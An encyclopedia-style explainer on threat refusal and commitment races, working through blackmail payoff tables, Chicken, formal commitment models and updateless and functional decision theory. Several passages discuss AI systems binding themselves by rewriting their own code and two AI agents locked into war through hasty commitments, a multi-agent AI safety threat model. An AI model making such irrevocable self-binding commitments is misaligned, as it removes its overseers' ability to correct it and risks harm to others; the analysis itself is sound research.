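# Must a policy of refusing threats be fixed before others commit?

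## Threats, committed demands and the policy of refusing them

A policy of refusing threats is a standing rule never to give in to a threat, even when giving in would cost less than the threatened harm. A state that will not negotiate with terrorists follows a rule of this kind. It may lose some hostages by it, and it hopes that fewer people will take hostages later. The reasoning is simple enough. Whoever makes a threat wants the concession and usually gains nothing from the harm itself, so an agent that never concedes gives others no reason to threaten it. (An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses between actions: a person, a state, an AI system.)

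The policy of refusing threats is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and in decision theory, which asks what makes a choice rational. People who work on the safety of advanced AI have also argued over it since about 2009, partly because a program might be able to bind its future conduct more firmly than any person can. Much of their disagreement is about timing, because the policy deters only someone who knows about it, and a blackmailer may have committed to carrying out his threat before he finds out.

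### Threats, warnings and commitments

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a statement that the speaker will do something if the other side does not comply, when he would plainly prefer not to do it once that moment came. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers any announcement of harm to come. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, assuming he has no wish to kill anyone. If he says he will call the police, Schelling calls that a warning, because the landowner would want to do so anyway.

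*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an article on the ethics of ultimatums, distinguishes threats from warnings slightly differently, using an example from Martin Gunderson. A dancer who tells his partner that he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time is warning her, but if he says he will do it on purpose, he is threatening her. This test depends on intention, so the landowner's call to the police would also count as a threat. The article also reports an objection to Schelling's test from the philosopher Robert Nozick: a man can threaten while secretly hoping for resistance, because resistance would give him a pretext. That seems right about the ordinary meaning of "threat". Schelling's test is still more useful for studying refusal, since refusing cannot discourage someone who wants to do the harm anyway.

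A *threat* is a declared intention to do something that would hurt both sides unless the other side complies, though people disagree about which demands count as threats. The *demander* is the agent that makes the threat or insists on a certain share of something being divided. The *target* is the agent that must yield or refuse.

Carrying out the threat would harm both sides, so once the target has refused, the demander gains nothing by doing it. Schelling observes that nobody believes a man who threatens to blow up the whole room if the window stays open, unless he has somehow left himself no choice. He needs a *commitment*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, defines this as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or very costly. A commitment is credible when others believe that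 the agent will follow through.

There are many ways to commit. A driver can go too fast to stop. A negotiator can stake his reputation, or sign a contract with a third party that fines him for backing down, though the fine binds him only if it is at least as large as what he would save by backing down. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. Most real commitments are easier to escape than that, but arguments about refusing threats tend to assume the extreme case, a commitment that the agent cannot or will not undo.

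A demander has to bind itself both to harm the target if it refuses and to leave it unharmed if it yields. The second commitment matters because nobody would pay a ransomware gang that was going to keep the files locked anyway. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it might meet. A *refuser* is a target whose policy is never to yield to a threat, even when the demander has bound itself to do the harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that negotiate on someone's behalf, lists committing such a system never to give in as an existing approach to bargaining, so the idea has moved some way from thought experiment towards engineering.

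### Two blackmail games

Two invented cases of blackmail illustrate the reasoning. In one, a crime boss holds evidence of a newly elected mayor's dark secrets. In the other, a baron demands money from a countess to keep quiet about their affair. In each pair of numbers, the target's payoff comes first and the demander's second. Higher numbers are better, and zero is how things stand if nobody makes a threat.

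| Outcome | Mayor's game (mayor, crime boss) | Countess's game (countess, baron) |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| The target yields | (-10, +20) | (-10, +10) |
| The target refuses and the demander carries out the threat | (-100, -1) | (-100, -100) |

The mayor and the countess each lose 10 if they yield, and 100 if they refuse and the demander exposes them. But the demanders stand to lose very different amounts. The crime boss loses 1 by exposing the mayor, so one successful demand, which gains him 20, makes up for twenty failures. Exposing the countess would ruin the baron too. He would lose 100, as much as he would gain from ten successful demands, so he needs a much stronger commitment before anyone will believe him.

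Suppose that he has one, and that the countess thinks only about what will happen next. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) calls an agent of this type a consequentialist. It chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions and does not care how its options came about, even if through someone's malice. (Moral philosophers use the word more widely.) The countess can pay and end at -10, or refuse and end at -100. Perhaps the baron would have left her alone had he expected a refusal, but that is in the past and changes neither number, so she pays. The mayor, facing the same two numbers, pays as well.

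It does not help the countess that the baron would suffer as much as she would. Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. He was rejecting the view of the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more. A driver who threatens to smash his new car into another driver's old one may well get his way, provided the other driver believes him, because the other driver only has to compare his own loss from yielding with his own loss from the crash.

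*The Blackmail Equation*, a blog post that credits its model to the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains how the baron arrives at his threat. He has four policies, one for each combination of telling or keeping quiet after the countess pays and after she does not. For each, he works out what she would do if she took that policy as settled. If he would always keep quiet, she does not pay and both stay at zero. If he would always tell, she still does not pay, and both end at -100. Under the perverse policy of telling only if she pays, she does not pay and both stay at zero. Only blackmail, in which he keeps quiet if she pays and tells if she does not, earns him anything, because she pays and he gains 10.

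Since the countess pays, the baron never has to carry out the threat he has committed to, so within the model its size does not matter to him. He could also promise to sell his children into slavery and burn down his palace without changing the result. Schelling had made a similar point, that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. But the result depends on the countess never making a mistake. If there is some chance that she misunderstands the threat or does not behave as the baron expects, he has to take the possible loss of 100 into account. The same risk would matter much less to the crime boss, who stands to lose only 1.

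The derivation also depends on an asymmetry between the two players. The countess takes the baron's policy as fixed and adjusts to it. The baron knows this and treats her choice as something he can influence. If the positions are reversed, the baron has to take it as fixed that she will never pay. He then gets -100 from a threat that he must carry out and 0 from leaving her alone, so he leaves her alone. A crime boss facing a mayor with the same policy gets -1 from a threat and 0 from staying away, so the boss also stays away, but by a much smaller margin. As *The Blackmail Equation* points out, two agents cannot both hold the favourable position over each other, so much depends on which of them holds it.

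### Chicken and the commitment race

In the game of Chicken, either player can become the demander, whereas in the blackmail stories it is clear from the start who can threaten whom. Bertrand Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, described Chicken as a sport of "youthful degenerates" and likened the nuclear policy of his day to it. Two drivers speed towards each other along the middle of a straight road, and both may die if neither swerves. Each driver would most like the other to swerve alone, then for both to swerve, then to swerve alone, and would least like to crash. So a driver's best reply is to swerve if the other is certain to go straight, and to go straight if the other is certain to swerve.

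A driver can exploit this by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. The other driver sees that he can no longer swerve, and gives way. Giving up the ability to steer wins him the game, but only if the other driver is watching and can still steer. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, each expecting to win, they crash.

The same thing can happen over the price of a house. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. When buyer and seller meet face to face, the first to name a price with those words gets it, as long as the other would still rather trade than walk away. If they bargain by letter, each is bound by an offer on signing it, but the other learns of it only when it arrives and may by then have signed an incompatible offer, which prevents a sale that both wanted.

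Kokotajlo called the general problem a *commitment race*. Each side gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done, so consequentialists "want to make commitments as soon as possible". He describes them as bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and as cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. A child may refuse to hand over lunch money because paying once would invite more bullying, but that concern can be too weak when the stakes are high. Among agents like these, whoever commits early can largely control what the others do later.

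An agent that hurries to commit does so when it knows least. All the agents would do better if they all waited and learned more, but each has a reason to commit before the others. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve, after thinking only briefly, to resist and heavily punish bullies. They have slightly different ideas of what a reasonable request is, and when they meet years later they are locked into war. He expected the danger to be greater for AI than for people, because a program could commit itself by altering its own code and because reputation might restrain it less. He opens the essay by calling its claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and ends it still unsure whether the problem is a big one.

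Much of the later argument depends on a remark in *The Commitment Races problem* that "first" and "later" refer to the order in which each agent learns about the others and makes its choices, not to clock time. A consequentialist adapts each choice to the commitments it has learned about by then. Suppose the mayor privately swears in January never to pay a blackmailer, and the crime boss binds himself in March without having heard of it. Her oath came first by the calendar but had no effect on his decision. Now suppose the boss understands her so well that he can tell she would refuse before she has even considered the matter. Her refusal then shapes his choice although she has yet to make it, so it comes first in the sense that counts for the race. This would take unusual insight between people, but an AI system able to read another system's code might do it routinely.

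This also means there may be no winner. If each side binds itself before learning that the other has done so, each has moved first from its own point of view, and their commitments conflict.

Whether refusal helps the target depends on the kind of demander it meets. A *responsive demander* threatens only targets that it expects to yield. Once it knows that it faces a refuser, it makes no threat, and both games end at (0, 0). A *committed demander* has bound itself to demand, and to punish refusal, whatever the target's policy is. A refuser that meets one ends at -100 in either game, when it would have lost only 10 by yielding. The refuser therefore seems to be in a race to make its refusal known before the demander is bound. The demander has the same reason to hurry and could even bind itself to ignore refusals, which invites a counter-commitment from the target, and so on without an obvious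 end. Some decision theorists deny that the order matters to an agent that chooses a whole policy at once and keeps to it whatever it learns afterwards.

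## The case that refusal must come first

On one view, a policy of refusal is worth having only if demanders learn of it before they commit to threatening the target. A story about a mayor and a crime boss shows how hard it is to inform the demander in time when both sides are in a hurry.

### The hypnotised mayor

Suppose nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. A newly elected mayor livestreams a session in which a hypnotist implants the suggestion that she will never give in to blackmail. Many people had been planning to blackmail her, but they watch the stream and give up because she can no longer pay them.

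This works so well that every new mayor does the same on the first day in office. Then a candidate with a lot to hide wins an election, and that evening the local crime boss sends her a video. It shows a hypnotist conditioning him to blackmail the new mayor and to expose her if she doesn't pay, even if she has had the treatment. If she keeps her appointment the next morning, the outcome will now be -100 for her and -1 for him. Without the treatment she can pay and lose only 10, so she cancels the appointment and pays.

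The next candidate sees the hypnotist before her campaign begins. The boss, expecting this, has gone years earlier and is bound to blackmail whoever holds the office. A politician who foresaw that would go earlier still, as a student. Each step makes sense given the one before, but neither side can pick a date that is early enough, because the other could have picked an earlier one.

The commitments can also become more elaborate. The mayor commits to refusing, the boss commits to ignoring refusals, the mayor commits to ignoring any commitment to ignore refusals, and so on. After the first exchange, these additions don't change what either side does. A mayor who never pays already wouldn't pay a boss who ignores refusals, and a boss who threatens every mayor would already threaten one who ignores his commitment. The only remaining question is which of them learned of the other's commitment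 while still free to adapt to it.

### "Who precommits first wins"

People were making this argument well before Kokotajlo named the commitment race. In 2010, Stuart Armstrong posted *The Blackmail Equation*, in which a baron blackmails a countess. A commenter asked what stopped the countess from having already committed never to respond to blackmail, and the reply was "Who precommits first wins". If the baron has already bound himself to expose her unless she pays, a later vow to refuse doesn't help her, because she expects him to expose her anyway. Her vow makes sense only if she makes it, and he knows about it, before he announces his threat.

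The same commenter also concluded that if all such commitments are public, the baron's and the countess's rule each other out, so anyone who sees him threaten her can be sure she had not committed to refuse. That follows only if neither ever commits without knowing about the other's commitment. When both do, as in Kokotajlo's story of the two AI systems locked into war, one side makes the threat even though the other has committed to refuse.

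Another comment in the thread, like Kokotajlo later, took "first" to refer to the order of learning, not to dates. Learning that the baron is already bound makes an exception seem rational "in just this one case". The countess may be sincere about refusing blackmailers in general, but this baron cannot back down, so refusing him would only cost her 100. She could pay him and keep her rule for everybody else. The commenter put "rational" in quotation marks and thought that an agent does better overall by ruling out such exceptions, because allowing them makes the situations that call for them more likely. The commenter granted, though, that making the exception can be in the interest of someone already in such a situation.

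The countess might try to write exceptions that nobody could exploit. One suggestion in the thread was that she pay only blackmailers who would have gone ahead even against someone certain never to pay, and refuse any who had made themselves that way to take advantage of the exception. She would pay a born fanatic but refuse a boss who had himself hypnotized for this purpose. Anyone who knows of this rule has no reason to visit the hypnotist. But a boss who was hypnotized before he heard of it is still bound to go ahead, and under her rule she must refuse him and lose 100. To deter him, the rule has to reach him before he commits himself, just as a plain refusal does.

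A different proposal was for the countess to vow that if the baron blackmailed her, she would refuse to pay and also reveal the affair herself. A baron who is only bluffing risks nothing by blackmailing someone who would simply refuse, because he can keep quiet afterward, but he would lose 100 if he blackmailed this countess. The commenter who proposed this also saw that the baron could respond by vowing to blackmail her no matter what, and expected a "precommitment arms race" that would go on until one side gave way or both were miserable.

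### Policies as moves in a game

The argument is easier to check if each side chooses a whole policy instead of a single action. The demander can be committed or responsive. The target can be a refuser or an *exception-maker*, which refuses responsive demanders but yields to committed ones. These are the results with the payoffs from the mayor example, with the mayor's payoff first and the boss's second.

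| | Mayor is a refuser | Mayor is an exception-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Boss is committed | (-100, -1) | (-10, +20) |
| Boss is responsive | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Neither mayor would pay a responsive boss, because he could still back off, so he makes no threat and gets nothing.

Suppose the mayor chooses first and the boss sees her choice. If she is a refuser, he gets -1 by committing and 0 by staying responsive, so he stays responsive. If she is an exception-maker, he can get 20 by committing, so he commits. She therefore gets 0 as a refuser and -10 as an exception-maker, so she chooses to be a refuser, and the game ends at (0, 0).

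If the boss instead chooses first and commits, the mayor gets -100 by refusing and -10 by making an exception, so she makes the exception. If he stays responsive, both get 0 whatever she does. Committing therefore gets him 20 and staying responsive gets him 0, so he commits, and the mayor ends with -10. Going first instead of second is worth 10 to the mayor and 20 to the boss.

The answer is less clear when the mayor and the boss choose without knowing each other's choice. The mayor's two policies do equally well against a responsive boss, but making an exception is better by 90 against a committed one. Making exceptions therefore *weakly dominates* refusing, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. Even a small suspicion that the boss has committed is enough to favor making exceptions. If she thinks the chance is one in a hundred, she loses 1 on average by refusing and 0.1 by making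 exceptions.

Refusal can still deter in this version of the game, in the sense that a refusing mayor and a responsive boss are in equilibrium. An equilibrium is a combination of policies in which neither side would gain by changing its own policy alone. The boss would lose 1 by committing, so he stays as he is. The mayor would gain nothing by becoming an exception-maker, but she would lose nothing by it either, so she has no positive reason to go on refusing, and the least doubt about the boss gives her a reason to stop. He in turn has to be very sure of her. Committing would bring him 20 if she paid and cost him 1 if she refused, so he stays away only if he puts the chance of a refusal at 20 in 21 or more, about 95 per cent. (The baron, who has 100 to lose and only 10 to gain, would stay away at anything above one chance in eleven.)

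In another equilibrium, the boss commits and the mayor pays. It is much sturdier, because the boss would give up 20 by leaving it and the mayor would lose a further 90. Game theorists often discard an equilibrium that rests on a weakly dominated policy, because players sometimes make mistakes and sensible opponents allow for them. When the boss and the mayor choose simultaneously, that standard discards the equilibrium with deterrence but keeps the one with extortion.

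Refusal does better when the boss knows about it before he chooses. The claim that exception-making dominates rests on comparing the mayor's policies while holding the boss's fixed, which is fair only if he cannot react to hers. A boss who can see her policy can threaten exception-makers and leave refusers alone. Against that plan the mayor gets 0 by refusing and -10 by making exceptions, so exception-making no longer dominates. This strengthens the case for the 2010 commenter's condition. The mayor has to make her refusal known before the boss chooses, because otherwise his choice cannot depend on it and she might as well have allowed herself exceptions.

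In practice the mayor may face many bosses, some of whom watch before they choose while others commit without looking. She loses 90 more by refusing a boss who has already committed than by paying him. Refusing saves her 10 for each boss who watches first and would have exploited a target who makes exceptions. So refusing is worthwhile only if it deters more than nine bosses for every one who commits before it can deter him. This calculation counts only the target's losses, so the countess, whose losses are the same as the mayor's, needs the same ratio, even though a baron is much easier to scare off than a crime boss.

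Kokotajlo allowed in *The Commitment Races problem* that a would-be victim can escape by committing first not to give in, but later stressed that both sides have the same incentive to commit early. The mayor only wants people to leave her in peace, yet an agent that wants to be harder to exploit has the same reason to commit early as one that wants to exploit others, and above all to do so before it thinks about what the others will do. Its decision then doesn't depend on theirs, while theirs may come to depend on it. A demander can even reason as the refuser does, that if he adjusts his demands to avoid a fight, others will learn to push him around, so he had better bind himself never to adjust them.

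Kokotajlo also separated exploitation from harm. An agent that never gives in to threats cannot be exploited by them, because nobody profits from threatening it, but it can still get hurt. In the table, the boss makes a loss when he meets a refuser, but the mayor still ends up at -100. Kokotajlo suspects that other differences between the two sides favour restraint, but he is not confident that they are enough to solve the problem.

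### Commitments about commitments

Formal models of commitment usually stop the regress by assuming that the players commit in a given order. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, do so because conditional commitments can contradict each other. If one player vows to copy whatever the other does, and the other vows to do the opposite, one of them will have to break a vow. They assume that circumstances force or permit some players to commit earlier than others, and do not try to explain where this order comes from.

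One of their games shows what "first" means in such a model. Row chooses top or bottom, Column chooses left or right, and Row's payoff is listed before Column's.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Row plays bottom | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |

Left is better for Column whatever Row does, so without commitments Row plays top and each gets 2. But Column can bind himself to play right if Row plays top, and left if Row plays bottom. Row then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so Row plays bottom and Column gets 3. If Row played top, Column would do better to back down and play left, so the threat works only if he has bound himself before Row acts. Like a blackmailer, Column commits first and acts last.

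Harrenstein and colleagues prove that committing first never hurts when there are only two players and they can make conditional commitments of this kind. Suppose Column would end up with some outcome if Row committed first. No action of Row's can guarantee her more than that outcome gives her, or she would have committed to that action instead. Column therefore has an answer to each of her actions that leaves her no better off than that outcome would. If he commits first, he can promise the same outcome, threaten those answers if she does anything else, and do at least as well as before. The proof depends on the commitments being conditional. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who publicly commits to rock will lose, but one who commits to playing whatever beats the other's choice will win.

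They also look at commitments about commitments, which they call inductive, such as "if you dare to commit to that, I will do this". With two players these add nothing to ordinary conditional commitments, which fits the observation that the mayor and the boss soon run out of new things to vow. With three players they can matter a great deal. In one example, Mat and Row both want Row to play bottom, which would give her 3. Column would rather she played top, and can force her to by threatening to leave her with nothing if she plays bottom. Mat has no ordinary conditional commitment that prevents this. But if he commits first, he can vow that if Column makes that threat and Row then plays top, he will choose an option that gives Row 4 and Column at most 1. Column gets 3 if he makes no threat, so he makes none. Mat could deter the threat because he committed before Column was in a position to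 threaten anyone.

With three players, committing earlier is not always better. Harrenstein and colleagues give another game in which Row and Mat want the same things, but Mat is badly placed to make threats. If Mat has to commit first, Column can hold both of them to a payoff of 1. If Row commits first and Mat last, Row can threaten Column effectively and both allies get 2. So the rule that a player should always hurry to commit applies to two-player games. When a target has an ally who is better placed to make threats, it may do better to let the ally commit first.

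*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies commitments that nobody can revoke and that can depend on what other people commit to. It opens with the letters of last resort, in which each incoming British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. A letter that orders retaliation should deter an attack if the enemy knows about it. In the paper's variation, spies report that the enemy has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the prime minister writes such a letter, and that enemy spies will find out what the letter says. Ordering retaliation would now bring on the attack, and forbidding it would leave Britain defenceless. The crime boss's video puts the mayor in much the same position on election night, since in both stories the commitment meant to prevent harm now brings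 it on.

If the prime minister had been able to commit first, he or she could have written in the letter that Britain would order no retaliation if its enemy ordered none, and would otherwise attack pre-emptively. The enemy would then have complied. Landis and Schwartzbach conclude that there is "a decided first mover advantage", and that a contest that might have taken many moves is over once the commitments are in place.

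They give a simple condition for what the player who commits first, the leader, can achieve when both players see everything that happens. The leader can push the follower into an outcome if the leader could otherwise bring about something the follower likes less. As with the baron's threat, it does not matter how bad that would be for the leader. Both the boss and the mayor meet the condition. If the boss commits first, he can make the mayor pay, because she prefers -10 to -100. If the mayor commits first, she can make him stay away, because he prefers 0 to -1. His preference is far weaker than hers, but a weak preference is enough in a model where nobody makes mistakes, so the outcome depends on who commits first.

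A third party may be able to deter a threat if it commits before the threatener does. In *The Blackmail Equation* Armstrong gives the countess a brother, an archduke, who tells the baron that he will shoot him if he either blackmails her or reveals the affair. Armstrong thought this would work if the baron had to take the archduke's policy as fixed, just as the countess has to take the baron's. Landis and Schwartzbach show the same dependence on timing in a three-player game. An attacker threatens that if the victim defies him, he will make a move that leaves the last choice to a third player. Without a prior commitment, the third player would then choose the option that is worst for the victim, so the victim gives in. If the third player can commit before the attacker does, it can vow to choose the milder option whenever the attacker makes this threat. The victim would then rather defy the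 threat than submit, so the attacker does better not to make it.

If the third player commits last, the rescue fails. By then everyone else has committed, so the third player knows whether it will have to carry out any vow it makes. Choosing the milder option would leave it worse off, so it does not vow to. The victim foresees this and submits. More generally, they show that once one player has a threat that works, letting another player commit last cannot undo it. This is about as close as the formal literature comes to proving that refusal must come first, though it applies only to players who commit in a known order and see what others have done before them.

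*Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, Landis and Schwartzbach's informal account of this research, tells the story from the refuser's side. Boris programs a computer to blow up the world unless Alice gives him her sandwich, shows her the code, and gets the sandwich. At breakfast the next day, when there is nothing to fight over, she tells him that her own computer can read his programs and will refuse to give up her sandwich if he tries again. At lunch she puts the last sandwich in a box that only the computer can open. Boris has his program ready to run, but he realises that it would now blow up the world for nothing, and goes without. If she had told him about the box after he had run the program, they would all have died.

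Such commitments could be built from smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain where anyone can read them and their creators can no longer stop them. But no program can work out in every case how another program will behave. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that a demander could avoid this problem by insisting that the target publish one particular contract, and then checking for an exact match. That contract would bind the target to pay, and publishing any other, including a refusal, would trigger the punishment. They did not think such attacks were feasible on the blockchains of the time, where it is very hard for one contract to inspect another, but they worried that later systems would allow them.

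In both models, a player who commits second takes the earlier commitments as given and chooses the best response to them. A mayor who behaves like this will pay on election night, and could have avoided paying only by seeing the hypnotist sooner. Critics reply that she doesn't have to behave like this, because she never adopted her policy on a particular date, so there is no race to commit first.

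## The case that the order of commitment does not matter

The mayor who pays on election night takes it as given that the boss is already bound, so she would lose 100 by refusing and only 10 by paying. She could instead follow the policy that would have looked best before she knew anything about this boss. For an agent that decides this way, it makes no difference whether the boss visited the hypnotist last week or thirty years ago.

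### Choosing a policy by the prior

*Updateless decision theory* is the best-known theory of this kind. Wei Dai first described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place. An agent's *prior* is the set of beliefs it holds before it learns anything about the case. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior, even after it learns which situation it is in. The policy may prescribe different actions for different observations, but the agent does not drop it because the news is bad. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, the forum's wiki entry, such an agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, without having to think of them all beforehand.

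The standard illustration is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that never lies and is very good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. (Nesov's prize was $10,000, but the smaller sum works as well.) The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money. The agent had never heard of the game until now, so it could not have committed to paying beforehand.

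An updateless agent pays the $100, even though paying now looks like a $100 loss, because it judges a policy by its expected value before the toss. At that point, a policy of paying had an even chance of losing $100 or winning $1,000, which is worth $450 on average, while a policy of keeping the money was worth nothing.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the general rule as a formula:

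EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy and E is one way that events might go. M(f, E) is the agent's prior probability of E if its policy is f, and U(E) is how good E would be for the agent. The policy's expected utility is the sum of M(f, E) × U(E) over every possible E. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility and does what it prescribes for the present situation. As McAllister notes, none of the calculation depends on what the agent has observed, so the agent could do it once and remember the answer.

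Dai's original version rated each action separately, but he later changed it to rate whole policies. *Updateless Decision Theory* explains the change with another coin toss. The agent sees how the coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice if the coin had landed the other way. If the agent considers each side of the coin separately, it may take the $10 because it expects that it would take $10 on the other side. Comparing whole policies shows it that taking $20 on both sides is best.

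Dai argues that a choice made now should count towards a prediction Omega has already made, because the world can be pictured as a program that calls the agent's decision procedure in more than one place. One call determines what the agent does when Omega asks for the money, and another takes place inside Omega's prediction. The procedure gives the same answer in both places, or nearly the same if Omega is slightly unreliable, so an agent choosing an answer has to consider its effects in both.

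Which policy is better still depends on the prior. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a commenter imagined a second being that rewards only people who would refuse to pay Omega. If this being also gives $1,000, and the agent will meet one being or the other, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting the second being is below 9 in 29, or about 31 per cent. Whether to refuse threats also depends on the prior. Updateless decision theory contains no rule against giving in, and an updateless agent refuses only when refusing has the higher expected utility.

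### The mayor without a hypnotist

If every demander in the mayor's game predicts her correctly, her payoffs are the same as when she commits openly before the boss chooses. She gets 0 if she refuses everyone, because the boss foresees it and leaves her alone. She gets -10 if she makes exceptions, because he foresees that too and has himself hypnotised. She also gets -10 if she pays everybody. She therefore refuses everyone, because that policy has the highest expected utility.

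The boss only needs to be able to work out how she decides. She has not visited a hypnotist, sworn an oath or livestreamed anything. Going to the hypnotist earlier would not help him, because whenever he considers it, he will predict the same refusal and see that going would leave him worse off.

Making exceptions no longer dominates refusing when the boss predicts her policy correctly, just as when he can see it. A boss who predicts correctly never commits to threatening someone who will refuse, so the sum no longer includes the outcome in which she loses 100.

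### Blackmail in functional decision theory

Functional decision theory supports a similar conclusion. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which may be computed in several places at once. Two working calculators will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. The relation between an accurate predictor and the person it predicts is much the same. Yudkowsky and Soares think that when an agent imagines choosing differently, it should also imagine the prediction being different, even if the predictor made it yesterday. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, the agent holds the prediction fixed because nothing it does now can cause a change in the past.

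The blackmailer has a secret that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program to publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it, and it stops only if the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She is a perfect predictor and starts the program only if she foresees that the target will pay.

A target that follows causal decision theory compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. The blackmailer can see this coming, so she starts the program. A target that follows functional decision theory compares two whole chains of events. If its decision function says "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and it loses $1,000. If the function says "refuse", she never starts it. The target refuses, and would refuse even with the blackmail letter in its hand. (Whether refusing is still rational at that point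 is a separate question, and the philosopher Derek Parfit thought that it was not.)

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the causal target would gladly have paid beforehand to bind itself to refuse. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it is also rational to act, predictably, as though one had. An agent that can do this avoids the trouble and expense of binding itself, and does not have to foresee each kind of blackmail in time to prepare.

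They also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. If she wrongly takes a refuser for a payer 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the target refuses. It does so even when it knows that it is one of the unlucky refusers she has misjudged. If the error rate rises to 0.11 per cent, refusing costs $1,100 on average and the target pays. (The paper prints the higher rate as 0.011 per cent, evidently a slip.)

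The error rate that a refuser can tolerate is the cost of paying divided by the harm threatened. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an earlier example, in which a researcher demands $100 million from an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. The researcher can predict the system perfectly and wants the money in exchange for keeping a virus from crashing the market, which would cost each of them at least $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein use the case to show that an agent following causal decision theory invites the threat by paying, but their figures are also useful for comparison.

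| Case | Loss from paying | Loss from refusing a threat | Refuse if refusers are misjudged less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that publishes a secret | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| Mayor and crime boss | 10 | 100 | 1 time in 10 |
| Market-crashing virus | $100 million | $150 million | 2 times in 3 |

On this reasoning, a small demand backed by an enormous threat is the hardest kind to refuse, because even rare mistakes by the demander make giving in the better policy. The mayor is no worse off refusing as long as the demander is wrong about refusers at most one time in ten.

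Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out which things in the world depend on an agent's decision function, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the subject. In their blackmail case, they stipulate the dependence: before starting the program, the blackmailer predicts what the target will do. A real target would have to judge whether the demander had made such a prediction.

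### "There is no first"

In the 2010 discussion under *The Blackmail Equation*, commenters answered the claim that whoever precommits first wins by saying that there is no "first" in precommitting. They argued that the way the countess reasons, which they called her source code, already determines what she would do if the baron blackmailed her, even if neither she nor anyone else has thought about it yet. On this view, when she vows to refuse, she is finding out what her strategy is and telling people about it, rather than adding a new restriction to her conduct.

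An opponent objected that people do change their strategies. Someone may lack the resolve to carry out a drastic action at ten o'clock but have it by eleven. The reply was that what the person would do at ten and what the person would do at eleven are two separate facts, and that making up one's mind in between changes neither.

They then turned to counterfactual mugging. The opponent was willing to pay Omega, having resolved some years earlier to pay in such cases. Asked whether it would matter if Omega had tossed the coin a thousand years ago, long before that resolution, the opponent said that only the time of learning about the mugging mattered. But in that case the coin had "committed" Omega to its demand before the opponent resolved to pay. If an ancient coin toss is no reason to keep the $100, it is hard to see why a baron's vow should be a reason to pay merely because it is older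 than the countess's.

By the end the two nearly agreed. Both accepted that timing matters for a narrow vow such as "I will not give in to Baron Chastity", which nobody can make before thinking of the baron. Neither thought it matters for a general strategy that already covers every case. The opponent still thought narrow vows were useful for humans, who may need one to strengthen their resolve.

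Another commenter turned the idea into a rule of thumb they called "free precommitment". Whenever an agent wishes it could go back and rewrite itself so that it had to do something now, it should do that thing. A baron who can read this rule in the countess's source code will see that binding himself would achieve nothing, so he won't do it.

The argument shows that a target need not perform any act of commitment before the demander commits, but not that the demander knows what the target would do. One commenter thought the main difficulty was communicating this. A program can hand over its code, but a countess can only say that she would refuse, and she could say the same if she were bluffing. If she would in fact pay, it does not help her that this fact is timeless.

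### Demanders who commit earlier

Yudkowsky has applied the same idea to commitment races, which he thinks happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. In his example, two players have $10 to divide and get nothing if they cannot agree. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6. He would accept just rarely enough that demanding $6 earns the other player no more on average than demanding $5. Committing earlier would not help the other player, because Yudkowsky's response depends on the size of the demand, not on when the other player committed to it.

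Mikhail Samin, who defends a similar rule, argues more generally that an agent can know when the other side committed without having to use that information. Suppose someone has bound himself to offer $4 out of the $10 whatever happens. If the target accepted this offer more readily than an ordinary offer of $4, it would be rewarding people for binding themselves, and could expect more of them to do so. Samin would therefore treat the two offers alike, so somebody who understands this has no reason to commit first.

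Both would sometimes accept an unfair offer, but the point about timing applies equally to outright refusal. A mayor who always refuses also ignores the date of the boss's visit to the hypnotist.

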